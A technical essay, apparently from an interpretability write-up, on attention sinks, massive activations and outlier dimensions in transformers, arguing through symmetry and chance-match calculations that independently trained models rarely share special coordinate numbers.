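This is the softmax function, and its weights always sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information the head moves. Lowering every score by 100 shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the weights don't change. Giving every token a low score therefore can't switch a head off.

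Many attention heads respond to something specific, such as an earlier mention of a name, that is absent most of the time. The head then has nothing useful to add, but its attention weights must still sum to one. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the surplus weight goes to the first token, which makes that token an attention sink. Its value vector is close to zero, so the head's output is too.

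Giving the first token nearly all the attention weight requires a large difference in scores. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if the other 999 each score 0, the first token needs a score of about 11.5 to get 99% of the weight. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) links this pressure to outliers that keep growing during training.

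*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax attention model that solves a particular task must form a sink, however it was trained. The task is to combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. ReLU attention can solve it without a sink because its weights don't have to sum to one. The proof covers only this simple task, but the task resembles what an attention head does when it looks for something that is usually absent.

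Sinks might also form when they serve no function in any head. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In its simplified setting, training alone drives the attention weights onto a single token, and by a related argument, massive activations could follow. The analysis doesn't involve Adam, so the by-product view could be right about attention even if it is wrong about the optimizer.

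### How one layer creates a massive activation

To send its surplus attention to the first token, a head has to detect that token whatever word it is. Massive activations make this easy because of the normalization before each attention block. If one of a vector's 4,096 entries is 2,622 and the others are around 0.2, its RMS is about 41, so normalization turns the large entry into 64 and the others into about 0.005. If the large entry were twice as big, it would still become 64. Almost no information about the word remains, so the head receives nearly the same vector in every text.

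*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes how this produces a sink. The head multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix to get a key. Since only a few entries of the vector matter, the key is always close to the same combination of a few rows of that matrix. The head can then learn queries that match this key and attend to it when no other key matches.

The same study traces where the large values come from. In LLaMA2-7B, an early feed-forward block multiplies two weighted sums of its input together, and for a special coordinate k the result is approximately

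output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalized input, s is a trigger direction and λ_k is a large constant. If x lines up twice as well with s, the output is four times as large. The special coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction but different constants, which explains why they become large together and in almost fixed proportions. Later layers add very little to these coordinates, so the values persist until a block near the end of the network cancels them.

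Meaning has little to do with what lines up with the trigger direction. The researchers placed every item in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checked whether it produced a massive activation. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced one there, but the same items rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that the models had hardly seen in training.

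Position matters because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has only itself, so early attention blocks apply the same transformation to it in every text, which moves it towards the trigger direction. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. A coordinate that responds to almost any word in first place is a poor candidate for anchoring any concept other than that position.

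Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, looked for the layer where massive activations originate in ten models from several developers. In every model, the activations appeared abruptly at a single early layer. It was layer 2 in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and a DeepSeek model, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Llama3.1-8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Models in the same family had this layer at the same or nearly the same position.

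Qwen3-4B was the model studied most closely. Before layer 7, the first token's vector was about as large as the other tokens' vectors. At layer 7, the normalization before the feed-forward block enlarged it more than the others, because its values were concentrated on the coordinates with the largest gains. The feed-forward block then amplified it much more. This happened at layer 7 for mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and open-ended text, and for inputs from 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. From that layer on, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input was.

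Removing only the normalization from that layer made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. With only the feed-forward block removed, large values still appeared in the middle of the network but faded in deeper layers. The feed-forward block is therefore the main cause, although other layers seem able to produce a weaker and less lasting version.

Researchers still dispute the details of how massive activations arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) finds that one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input triggers them once its value is extreme enough. It also reports that few models meet a condition required by an earlier 2026 explanation.

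Shi and colleagues also dispute the softmax account of sinks, arguing instead that sinks follow from the collapse of the first token's vector. This is hard to accept in full because their own attention maps already show a sink in the layer where the massive activation forms, and attention runs before the feed-forward block in that layer. They reply that the vector was already rigid by then. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that other normalization designs can suppress massive activations while sinks remain, so the large values can't be necessary for a sink. More likely, softmax creates the need for a sink and massive activations are one way to meet it.

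Both accounts explain the recurrence of massive activations through the architecture, not the concepts in the text. Neither account predicts which coordinate will be affected, and Shi and colleagues didn't compare the coordinate numbers across their ten models.

### Can content be privileged too?

Even if training creates a special coordinate for reasons unrelated to concepts, the model may still use it to store a concept, as GPT-2 did when Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned it on film reviews. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a recurring coordinate carries no concept just because it is a by-product of training. They have to test what it contains.

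A more ambitious reply is that content gives the residual stream its own privileged structure. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses an anchor direction, which is the direction the output head uses to score the token the model is about to predict, such as "Paris". This anchor changes with the predicted token, whereas an outlier dimension is always the same coordinate.

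The method records the model's vector for each prompt in a set and removes the part that lies along that prompt's own anchor. It then finds the directions in which the remaining vectors differ most between prompts. On short questions, the first group had about four directions and the second about ten, and neither number grew with the width of the model. The remaining thousands of dimensions went into a third group.

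Guda then scrambled each group while ten models continued 80 story openings, applying a fixed random rotation within the group at every step, about 70% of the way through the network. Scrambling the first group changed 64% of the continuations from the first token and turned 42.3% into a different kind of response, such as a request for clarification where the model had previously told the story. Scrambling the second group usually left the first several tokens unchanged, and only 8.8% of the responses changed in kind. When Guda scrambled 12 random directions instead, the first difference came after about 23 tokens on average.

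These results show that some directions matter much more than others for what the model writes next, but it is less clear that the predicted token makes them special. The first group contains the directions with the most variation, so scrambling it moves the vector further than scrambling random directions does. In a post about the work on the forum LessWrong, Guda acknowledges that the random directions are not a clean control, and that nobody has yet repeated the geometric analysis with a different token as the anchor. If a wrong token gave the same pattern, the pattern would depend little on the prediction.

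One of the main geometric findings is also close to what chance would produce. The anchor lies at 84 to 87 degrees to the directions of greatest variation, which Guda takes as a sign that models keep most variation away from the prediction. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically meet at about 89 degrees.

A comparison with ordinary variance ranking gives Guda better support. The comparison measures how tightly the vectors cluster in each group and how quickly that clustering fades from the first group to the third. Ranking directions by variance without first removing the anchor reproduced about 80% of this decline on the simplest prompts, but only 46% on the most varied set, which included code, mathematics and several languages. Removing the anchor therefore reveals structure that variance ranking alone does not, at least on varied text.

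Even if Guda's whole result holds up, it doesn't contradict the view that special coordinates are by-products of training. Rotating a model and its output head together would preserve every angle Guda measured but erase the outlier dimensions. The two kinds of privilege are therefore separate, and a model can have both. Guda's findings also don't support concept anchors, because the structure follows a direction that changes from one prediction to the next and isn't tied to any coordinate.

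The structure may also come from the architecture. Guda proposes that it arises because the output head picks one token by comparing the vector with thousands of directions, which works best if most other variation does not interfere with the comparison. All 18 models in the study have such an output head. If the proposal is right, the structure would recur in any model that predicts tokens this way, whatever concepts it had learned.

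## The case that a function recurs while its coordinate changes

The architecture and the optimizer may explain why a few hidden coordinates in LLaMA2-7B have huge values, but not why those coordinates are 1415 and 2533. On the third view, the random initial weights determine which coordinates are used. Training reliably produces certain functions, such as marking the first token so that attention heads can use it as a sink, but any coordinate could serve equally well. A model trained from a new seed should then perform the same function at a different coordinate.

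The function might be to carry a concept, such as whether the text is in French, or something more mundane, such as favouring frequent words, as some outlier dimensions do. The third view explains only why the index numbers of special coordinates should change, not what those coordinates do.

### Why the number should be arbitrary

Swapping coordinates 7 and 2533 throughout a model only exchanges their labels. Before training, developers fill the matrices with random numbers drawn from the same distribution for both coordinates, and they usually set all the normalization gains to 1. Swapping the two coordinates' starting weights therefore gives a different but equally likely starting point.

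Suppose we train the original and the exchanged version on the same text in the same order. At the start they make identical predictions, so their gradients are identical apart from the exchanged coordinate labels. Adam's updates then match in the same way, and so does every later step. If coordinate 2533 grows huge in the original run, coordinate 7 grows just as huge in the exchanged run.

A run is therefore as likely to make coordinate 7 huge as it is to make coordinate 2533 huge, and the same holds for any other pair. If a run produces one huge coordinate out of 4,096, each coordinate has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being the huge one.

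To state this for any relabelling π, let θ₀ be the starting weights and A the training procedure, including the text and its order. The argument needs two conditions:

π(θ₀) has the same distribution as θ₀

A(π(θ₀)) = π(A(θ₀))

The trained model is A(θ₀), and its relabelled copy is π(A(θ₀)). Under these conditions the copy equals A(π(θ₀)), which has the same distribution as A(θ₀). Training is therefore equally likely to produce a given model or its relabelled copy.

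Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the same conditions to test whether one model descends from another. They apply them to MLP neurons and note that standard random starting weights, gradient descent and Adam all satisfy them. The reasoning also applies to hidden coordinates if π relabels the embeddings, every layer and the output head together. Only one of the two models has to meet the conditions, provided the other is independent of it, which helps when a developer keeps its training method secret.

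If one run has m special coordinates and an independent run has n, they should share mn/d on average, where d is the width of the stream. Two models like LLaMA2-7B with 10 outlier dimensions each should share about 0.02. But under the looser threshold of Elhage and colleagues, two models might each have 40 outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They would share 1.25 on average, so a single match would not be evidence that coordinates recur.

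The training text can't change the odds that independent seeds use the same coordinate number for a concept. Even if every good model has to learn to recognize French, nothing in the text favors coordinate 2533 over coordinate 7. If independent seeds did agree more often than chance, the cause would have to be the model's design or starting weights, so the matching numbers wouldn't be evidence of a real concept.

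In an ordinary run, only the starting weights distinguish one coordinate from another. If coordinates 7 and 2533 started with identical weights everywhere, they would receive identical updates and stay identical throughout training.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces this symmetry to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen and cites later work suggesting that relabelling may not capture every way in which training runs are equivalent. The argument holds even if it doesn't. A relabelled copy of a run is as likely as the run itself, but two actual runs needn't be relabelled copies of each other. If they were, every unit in one would have an exact counterpart in the other.

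### When the numbers can match

The main exception is models that share initial weights. If two training runs with different "seeds" differ only in the order of the data, or one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the same coordinates can become special in both.

Zhu and colleagues show that such a link can survive extensive further training. Their tests match each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other and check whether the matched neurons have the same index. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the LLaMA 2 architecture, the tests detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, which is LLaMA 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in its original training.

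Models of different sizes can also share weights. Meta started Llama3.2-3B from a pruned Llama3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues traced each layer of the smaller model back to a layer of the larger one. Similar coordinates within a model family may therefore show only that the developer reused some weights.

Imitation alone doesn't have this effect. If a model with its own random weights learns from another model's outputs, its coordinate numbers have no reason to match, because outputs don't depend on how the hidden coordinates are numbered. (DistilBERT's outliers can match BERT's because its developers also started it from BERT's weights.)

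A design that gives coordinates fixed roles is another exception. The original transformer of 2017 adds a fixed code to the residual stream to represent each token's position t:

coordinate 2i: sin(t / 10000^(2i/d))

coordinate 2i + 1: cos(t / 10000^(2i/d))

The positional encoding repeats about every 6 tokens at coordinate 0 and roughly every 60,000 tokens at the last two coordinates. In a 500-token text, the last cosine stays very close to 1. Swapping coordinate 0 with the last one would change the model's input, so the two are not interchangeable. A function that needs a nearly constant value could therefore form at a high-numbered coordinate in every seed.

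Most of the models discussed so far don't have this problem. LLaMA and Pythia encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention heads, which doesn't change the residual stream's coordinates. GPT-2 and BERT add position vectors to the stream, but they learn these vectors from random starting values.

Zhu and colleagues mention two less common exceptions, in which a developer gives units different learning rates according to their numbers or uses the same fixed dropout pattern (which units to switch off at each training step) in both runs. If each run draws its own dropout pattern at random, the symmetry still holds on average. Rounding also disturbs the symmetry slightly, because the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the terms, but it is hard to see why this would favour the same coordinate in every run.

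### The same development in different places

The argument yields no prediction about layers. Their positions are not interchangeable, because layer 4 uses the output of layer 3. Attention heads within one layer are interchangeable, however, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) calls a head's position within its layer arbitrary.

Trott distinguishes five ways that parts of two models can correspond. The parts can perform the same function, develop at the same time in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Two models may correspond in some of these ways but not others.

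Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, and scored each head by the average share of attention it placed on the token just before the current one. Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the best head's score at each checkpoint. The heads' positions varied considerably more across seeds, and even more across model sizes.

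Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, a function closer to a concept. The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a good model should give it a different vector in each. They scored each model by how well the distances between such vectors predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They also looked for attention heads that attend from "lamb" back to "marinated".

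Across 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M, the scores changed sharply at similar points in all nine seeds, and attention to the helpful word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

Relabelling heads or coordinates cannot fully explain this variation, because it does not move anything to another layer. The variation was still limited, since the strongest heads tended to form in two of the model's six layers.

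The evidence that the development recurs is stronger than the evidence that the mechanism does. In the main release of Pythia-14M, disabling the chosen heads hurt the score substantially more than disabling other heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this ablation in the nine seeds, so for those we know only what the heads attend to. One of the two chosen heads also seems to do something simpler than separating meanings. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mostly to "of", the word just before "lamb". The recurring behavior may be previous-token attention, which happens to be useful for this task.

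### How much of the behaviour recurs

The third view assumes that different seeds learn the same functions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested how similar the seeds' predictions are. They used five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and compared the probabilities p and q that two seeds gave to each possible next token s:

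KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s) / q(s)]

This measure is zero if the two seeds make exactly the same prediction and grows as they disagree. Until about step 16, all the seeds gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then became much more similar until step 256, as they learned how common each word is, and moved apart until about step 2,000, while they were learning to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ones ended about as far apart as they had started.

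The models' average prediction error fell throughout training, even while the models were becoming less alike. Two seeds can therefore both get better at predicting text without becoming more similar. By the end, the models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

So the assumption holds better for large models and common words than for small models and rare words. The results also suggest that a narrow function can recur even if a model's overall behaviour does not. Pythia-14M is the smallest size in the comparison, yet its nine seeds developed similar attention patterns at about the same time. Fehlauer and colleagues compared only outputs, so their results can't show where any function is located.

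### Comparing models without comparing coordinates

In an earlier study, Ren and colleagues (2023) asked whether models trained from different random seeds hold the same information in different coordinates. They used 25 BERT models that differed only in seed, and called two models perfectly similar if a smooth, invertible function could turn one model's sentence vectors into the other's.

They looked for such a function with a neural network that works in small steps. Each step leaves some entries of the vector unchanged and uses them to rescale and shift the others, so the network can be run backwards. As a check, they transformed BERT vectors with a known function and tried to recover that function. Their network had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.14 for the best linear method. The check favoured their network, because the known function was a network of the same kind. When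 they applied the method to the real BERTs, they found that early layers were more alike across seeds than later ones, and that attention weights were more alike than the vectors themselves.

This fits the third view but is only weak evidence for it. An invertible function loses no information, but it can mix all the coordinates and bend straight directions into curves. Finding one wouldn't show that each model has a special coordinate, or even a special direction, for any given concept.

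The much newer *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) instead compares how sets of neurons relate to each other. It maps the MLP neurons that respond to abstract patterns found in many subjects, such as "the tipping point" or "winner takes all". Nordfors reports that sixteen models from eleven families each use their own neurons for these patterns, but that the sets of neurons are related in the same way. If the sets for two patterns are close in one model, they are close in the others.

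This claim concerns relations among sets, so the sixteen models could agree on every relation without sharing a single neuron number, as with the angles between concept vectors in *From Stories to Features*. The claim is hard to assess because Nordfors gives no figures for the agreement and doesn't say how he made the maps.

Nordfors did test one model, Qwen3.8-27B, by ablation, silencing sets of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, each about 4% of the total. With the tipping-point set silenced, the model identified the pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem as the Dunning-Kruger effect. It called the subject "Ecological Nonsense", which Nordfors counts as still naming the topic. He chose the published cases from a larger group of texts and acknowledges that the model often failed to retain the topic. The sets are very large and not cleanly separate, so even the results from this model do not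 support a single-unit anchor.

### Functions that move during one run

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 pieces of Python, such as the `for` loop and `len`, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. He found that, at least for MLP neurons, a function's location did not settle early in training and stay fixed, as it should have if the initial weights alone decided it. In neuroscience, "representational drift" means that the brain cells carrying information change while an animal's behaviour stays the same.

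In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measures each neuron's average activation on prompts where a word has a particular role, such as `for` beginning a loop. He then subtracts the neuron's average on prompts where the same word has another role, such as appearing inside a comment. He divides activations by the neuron's usual spread so that neurons with different ranges are comparable. The 5% of neurons with the highest results, 7,373 out of 147,456, are the "carriers". To measure noise, he repeats the process with a second set of prompts. In a trained model, the two sets of carriers overlap by 84%, compared with 5% for random sets.

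For 16 of the 169 constructs, the grammar determines what can follow at certain points, such as the colon after `for x in y`. The model's loss at these points had mostly stopped falling after 4% of training. But the carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing, though more slowly, at the last checkpoint, after 2 trillion tokens.

Ablation shows that the function moved to the current carriers. At the end of training, removing them raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the coordinates that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 14% of those earlier carriers were still carriers at the end of training.

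When a neuron left a construct's set, it returned at some later checkpoint 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set, so the movement isn't completely random. Wilam suggests that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and that training keeps moving among them.

This need not conflict with Llemma, whose neurons still matched LLaMA 2's numbering after 750 billion more tokens of training. A neuron can keep enough of its old weights to be recognizable and still drop out of the top 5% for one construct.

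Wilam's result comes from one training run of one model, and smaller sets may be more stable. He cites work by Yao and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia, in which the important attention heads kept changing but a few dozen neurons largely persisted. Hidden coordinates may also be harder to move than neurons, because all the layers share them. Still, the drift study shows that a function's location can depend on later training as well as on the starting weights.

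### Whether an anchor needs a fixed location

One objection is that a function with no fixed location is of little use as an anchor. A monitor that reads coordinate 2533 to detect French would be useless on the next model, where that coordinate probably does something else. If hidden coordinates drift as Wilam's neurons do, the monitor could also fail on the same model after more training.

The engineer can still reuse the search procedure by running it again on each model. Trott's minimum standard for calling two mechanisms the same is that they perform the same function, wherever they are. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* already selects its language coordinates this way. Wilam likewise locates the carriers again at every checkpoint, using the same prompts. The search can take few prompts, since a typical construct's profile closely matched the final one after 56 of the 720. The engineer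 could also correlate a new model's units with those of a model that researchers have already studied.

I find this reply convincing for engineering purposes, provided someone checks the result each time. A search for the top 5% of neurons always returns 5% of the neurons, even in a model with random weights. Wilam could tell real carriers from arbitrary ones because two sets of prompts agreed on only 28% of the carriers in an untrained model, and because removing the carriers from the trained model did specific damage. A search for hidden coordinates would need similar checks.

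The search would also need good examples. No rule determines whether an answer is honest or sycophantic in the way that Python's grammar determines whether `for` begins a loop. If the examples mix several behaviours, the search could find one of them in the first model and another in the second, and there would be no fixed coordinate number to reveal the mistake.

Even a careful search may find only role recurrence. For example, one model may represent French with a single coordinate and another with a direction spread over hundreds of coordinates.

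## Do independently trained models use the same coordinate numbers?

If the random starting weights decide which coordinate becomes special, two runs with different starting weights should share a special coordinate number only by chance. We can test this by listing the special coordinates of models with the same hidden width and looking for shared numbers.

### The reported numbers

Four studies give coordinate numbers for individual models, but each uses its own rule for which coordinates count as special. Sun and colleagues list the coordinates that hold massive activations. The other three start from the model's weights.

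BERT normalizes the stream at the end of every layer, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) call a coordinate an outlier if its gain and its bias are both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381, counting from zero. Setting the gains and biases of both coordinates to zero in every layer changed only 48 parameters but raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of other coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31.

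Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, use nearly the same rule but also require that disabling the coordinate lowers the model's accuracy on a reference task by an unusual amount. The task is usually MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, examine the four matrices of each attention block. Three read from the stream to make queries, keys and values, and the fourth writes the block's result back. Each hidden coordinate has a column in each reading matrix and a row in the writing matrix. A coordinate stands out in a matrix if the length of its column or row is more than four standard deviations above the average. The researchers call a coordinate persistent if it stands out in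 the same kind of matrix in at least three layers.

| Model | Width | Special coordinates | Lineage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 512 | 276, 444 | Separate run | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-medium, as published | 512 | 400, 427 | Separate run | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-medium, retrained | 512 | 417 | Separate run | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-medium, three more runs | 512 | 281 and 378; 378; 353 and 362 | Same starting weights for all three | Puccetti and colleagues |
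| BERT-base | 768 | 308, 381 | Separate run | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| MultiBERTs seed 1 | 768 | 218, 674 | BERT-base design, separate run | Puccetti and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 77, 588 | Separate run | Puccetti and colleagues |
| ViT-base (images) | 768 | 187, 759 | Separate run | Puccetti and colleagues |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 174, 638 | Separate run | Dewage and colleagues |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 4,096 | 3840 | Separate run | Dewage and colleagues |
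| LLaMA2-7B | 4,096 | 1415, 2533 | Separate run | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4,096 | 1512, 2533, 3431 | The same model | Dewage and colleagues |
| LLaMA3-8B | 4,096 | 373, 2977, 4055 | Separate run | Dewage and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 2070 | Separate run | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4,096 | 2070, 3398 | Perhaps started from Mistral-7B | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5,120 | 2100, 4743 | Separate run | Sun and colleagues |

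Within one model, selecting coordinates by different rules often gives the same result. In BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381 stand out in both the attention matrices and the normalization weights. In LLaMA2-13B, coordinate 2100 holds a massive activation, and Sun and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues had already found an outlier normalization weight there. But the results don't always match. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 hold massive activations, yet only 2533 is among the top three coordinates that Dewage and colleagues list, and the other two hold none. A fair comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same rule for both.

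Two of the BERT-medium runs that started from the same weights share coordinate 378. The only other coordinate number shared between models is 2070, which appears in Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, both made by Mistral AI.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Suppose one model has m special coordinates, another has n, and both have width d. If the numbers are random, the probability that the two models share none of them is

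P(no match) = C(d − m, n) / C(d, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Take two models of width 4,096 with two special coordinates each. The second model's first coordinate misses both of the first model's with probability 4,094/4,096, and its second coordinate then misses them with probability 4,093/4,095. That leaves a chance of about 0.1% that the models share at least one. At width 768, the chance is about 0.5%.

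The table shows no matches between different models of the same width, leaving out pairs that share or may share starting weights (Mistral with Mixtral, and the three BERT-medium runs with each other). If the coordinate numbers were random, we would expect about 0.1 matches among the remaining pairs, so finding none is consistent with chance.

The chance of a match rises quickly under a looser rule, because the expected number of matches is mn/d, so making each list ten times as long makes that number a hundred times as large. Rudman and colleagues' variance test shows how much longer the lists can get. Before fine-tuning, two coordinates in BERT and four in RoBERTa had at least five times the average variance. Across all the fine-tuning tasks and seeds, 62 different coordinates in BERT and 64 in RoBERTa passed the test at least once.

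| Lists compared | Width | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates in each model | 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| BERT (2) and RoBERTa (4), before fine-tuning | 768 | 0.01 | 1% |
| BERT (62) and RoBERTa (64), all fine-tuned copies | 768 | 5.2 | 99.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B (54) and LLaMA3-8B (164), persistent in attention weights | 4,096 | 2.2 | 89% |

If the coordinate numbers were random, the two long BERT and RoBERTa lists would be expected to share five outliers, and anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. Finding five shared outliers is therefore not evidence that the models converged on the same coordinates.

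Published data already contain a false match of this kind. Kovaleva and colleagues list candidate outliers for several components of each model, such as the bias of the attention output or the gain of the final normalization. If we count coordinates that are candidates in any component, BERT-small has six and BERT-medium has ten, and coordinate 193 is on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths at width 512 have an 11% chance of sharing a number. Coordinate 193 is also listed for different components, an attention bias in BERT-small and a normalization gain in BERT-medium. Under the stricter rule, which requires an outlying gain and an outlying bias in many layers, 193 doesn't qualify in either model, and the two models share no outlier coordinates.

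A rule for picking out special coordinates can be so loose that any two models must share some of them. "Super Weights" are individual weights that seem unusually important to a model. They lie in the matrices through which feed-forward blocks write to the stream, so each one feeds one hidden coordinate. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), the top 10,000 in the open model OLMo-1B feed 1,889 of its 2,048 coordinates. Any two models of that width with this many special coordinates must share at least 1,730 of them. In the larger OLMo-7B, the top 10,000 feed only 573 of 4,096 coordinates, whereas 10,000 weights placed at random would feed about 3,700. The larger model's top weights are therefore concentrated on fewer coordinates, but two random sets of 573 would still share about 80.

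Comparing many models, like loosening the rule, makes a coincidental match more likely. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if each model has only two special coordinates at width 4,096, there is a 17% chance that at least one pair will match. A researcher who reports one striking match should also report how many pairs they compared.

### Separate runs of the same design

Most models in the table differ in several ways at once. RoBERTa was trained on different data from BERT, and ViT-base was trained on images. These comparisons provide evidence against the idea that particular coordinate numbers belong to particular concepts, but they can't isolate the effect of the random seed.

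The closest comparison at width 768 is between BERT-base and a model from MultiBERTs, a set of models that Google researchers trained with the BERT-base design from different random starting weights. Puccetti and colleagues examined the seed 1 model, which has two outliers, as BERT-base does, but at coordinates 218 and 674 instead of 308 and 381. Removing 218 clearly reduced MNLI accuracy from about step 80,000 of training onwards, while removing 674 alone had much less effect.

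The seed's two outliers kept the same coordinate numbers at every checkpoint, up to step 2,000,000. Outlier coordinates therefore seem much more stable than the drifting MLP neurons in Wilam's study of OpenCoder, although this evidence comes from one seed of one design.

Kovaleva and colleagues made a similar comparison by accident when they noticed that BERT-base's outliers had different positions and signs in the Hugging Face files than in Google's own repository. Both versions had the same configuration. Changing a model's file format doesn't renumber its coordinates, so the two versions presumably come from separate training runs.

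BERT-medium gives three more comparisons. The published model has outliers at 400 and 427. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on a collection of books, only coordinate 417 passed their test. Puccetti and colleagues' three runs, which shared a different set of starting weights, had outliers at 281, 353, 362 and 378. No coordinate appears in more than one of these three sets.

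In total, that makes five comparisons between separate runs of the same design, and no shared numbers. How much can we conclude from five? If two runs shared a special coordinate half the time, five misses in a row would happen about 3% of the time. If they shared one a quarter of the time, it would happen about 24% of the time. The results therefore count strongly against the idea that special numbers usually come back, but they can't exclude an occasional match. (These percentages treat the five comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true because some of them involve the same model. The training data also differed in at least some cases.)

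The number of outliers does seem to recur, though the evidence is limited. BERT-small, BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, the published BERT-medium and MultiBERTs seed 1 all have two. However, Kovaleva and colleagues had to lower their threshold from three standard deviations to two to detect RoBERTa's, and their own BERT-medium had one.

### Runs that share their starting weights

Puccetti and colleagues did the opposite experiment with their three BERT-medium runs, keeping the starting weights and changing the text, mainly to test whether word frequency causes outliers. In the first run, they put a separator token after every sentence. In the second, they put one only at the end of each 256-token passage, which cut the number of separators roughly tenfold. In the third, they returned to sentence separators but replaced about half the occurrences of frequent words with random rare words.

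The first two runs both developed an outlier at coordinate 378. Removing it lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% in the first run and from 79.2% to 47.4% in the second. If the second run's one damaging outlier had landed at a random coordinate, the chance of it matching one of the first run's two would have been 2 in 512, or 0.4%, so the shared starting weights are a much better explanation than luck.

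The third run developed outliers at coordinates 353 and 362 instead, and removing either one lowered performance by less than three points. Training on different text led to different coordinates even from the same starting weights, so those weights alone don't determine the coordinate numbers.

This is consistent with the symmetry argument, which is about all possible starting weights taken together. Once a run has particular starting weights, the text can affect which coordinate grows.

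Whether two runs share an outlier coordinate also depends on the rule for counting outliers. Coordinate 281 counts as an outlier in the first run but not in the second, where removing it did no clear damage. Its weights may still have been unusually large in both runs.

Fine-tuning usually preserves the coordinates, as we'd expect, because it changes a model much less than training it from scratch on different text. Sun and colleagues compared pretrained models from the LLaMA2 and Mistral families with versions fine-tuned for conversation. The massive activations largely kept their positions and values. The one exception was that line breaks no longer produced massive activations in the conversational version of Mixtral.

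Despite this persistence, Kovaleva and colleagues have evidence that not every task needs these coordinates. When they fine-tuned BERT-base on a language task and then disabled coordinates 308 and 381, its scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. When they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, the scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. BERT can therefore learn these tasks nearly as well without the two coordinates, but fine-tuned copies normally inherit them and come to depend on them.

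### What the Mistral–Mixtral match shows

Because coordinates survive fine-tuning but rarely match between separate runs, a match can be evidence that two models come from the same training run. Sun and colleagues say that because Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B share coordinate 2070, Mistral AI may have fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral-7B. The two models also have the same width and number of layers, so copying weights from one to the other would have been straightforward.

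The match between Mistral-7B and Mixtral is strong evidence that the two models share an origin. With one coordinate in Mistral-7B and two in Mixtral, the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 2,048. Sun and colleagues studied six pretrained models of width 4,096, which form 15 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair would match by luck is higher, about 1.5%. But Mistral AI built both matching models, so a shared origin was already plausible for that pair.

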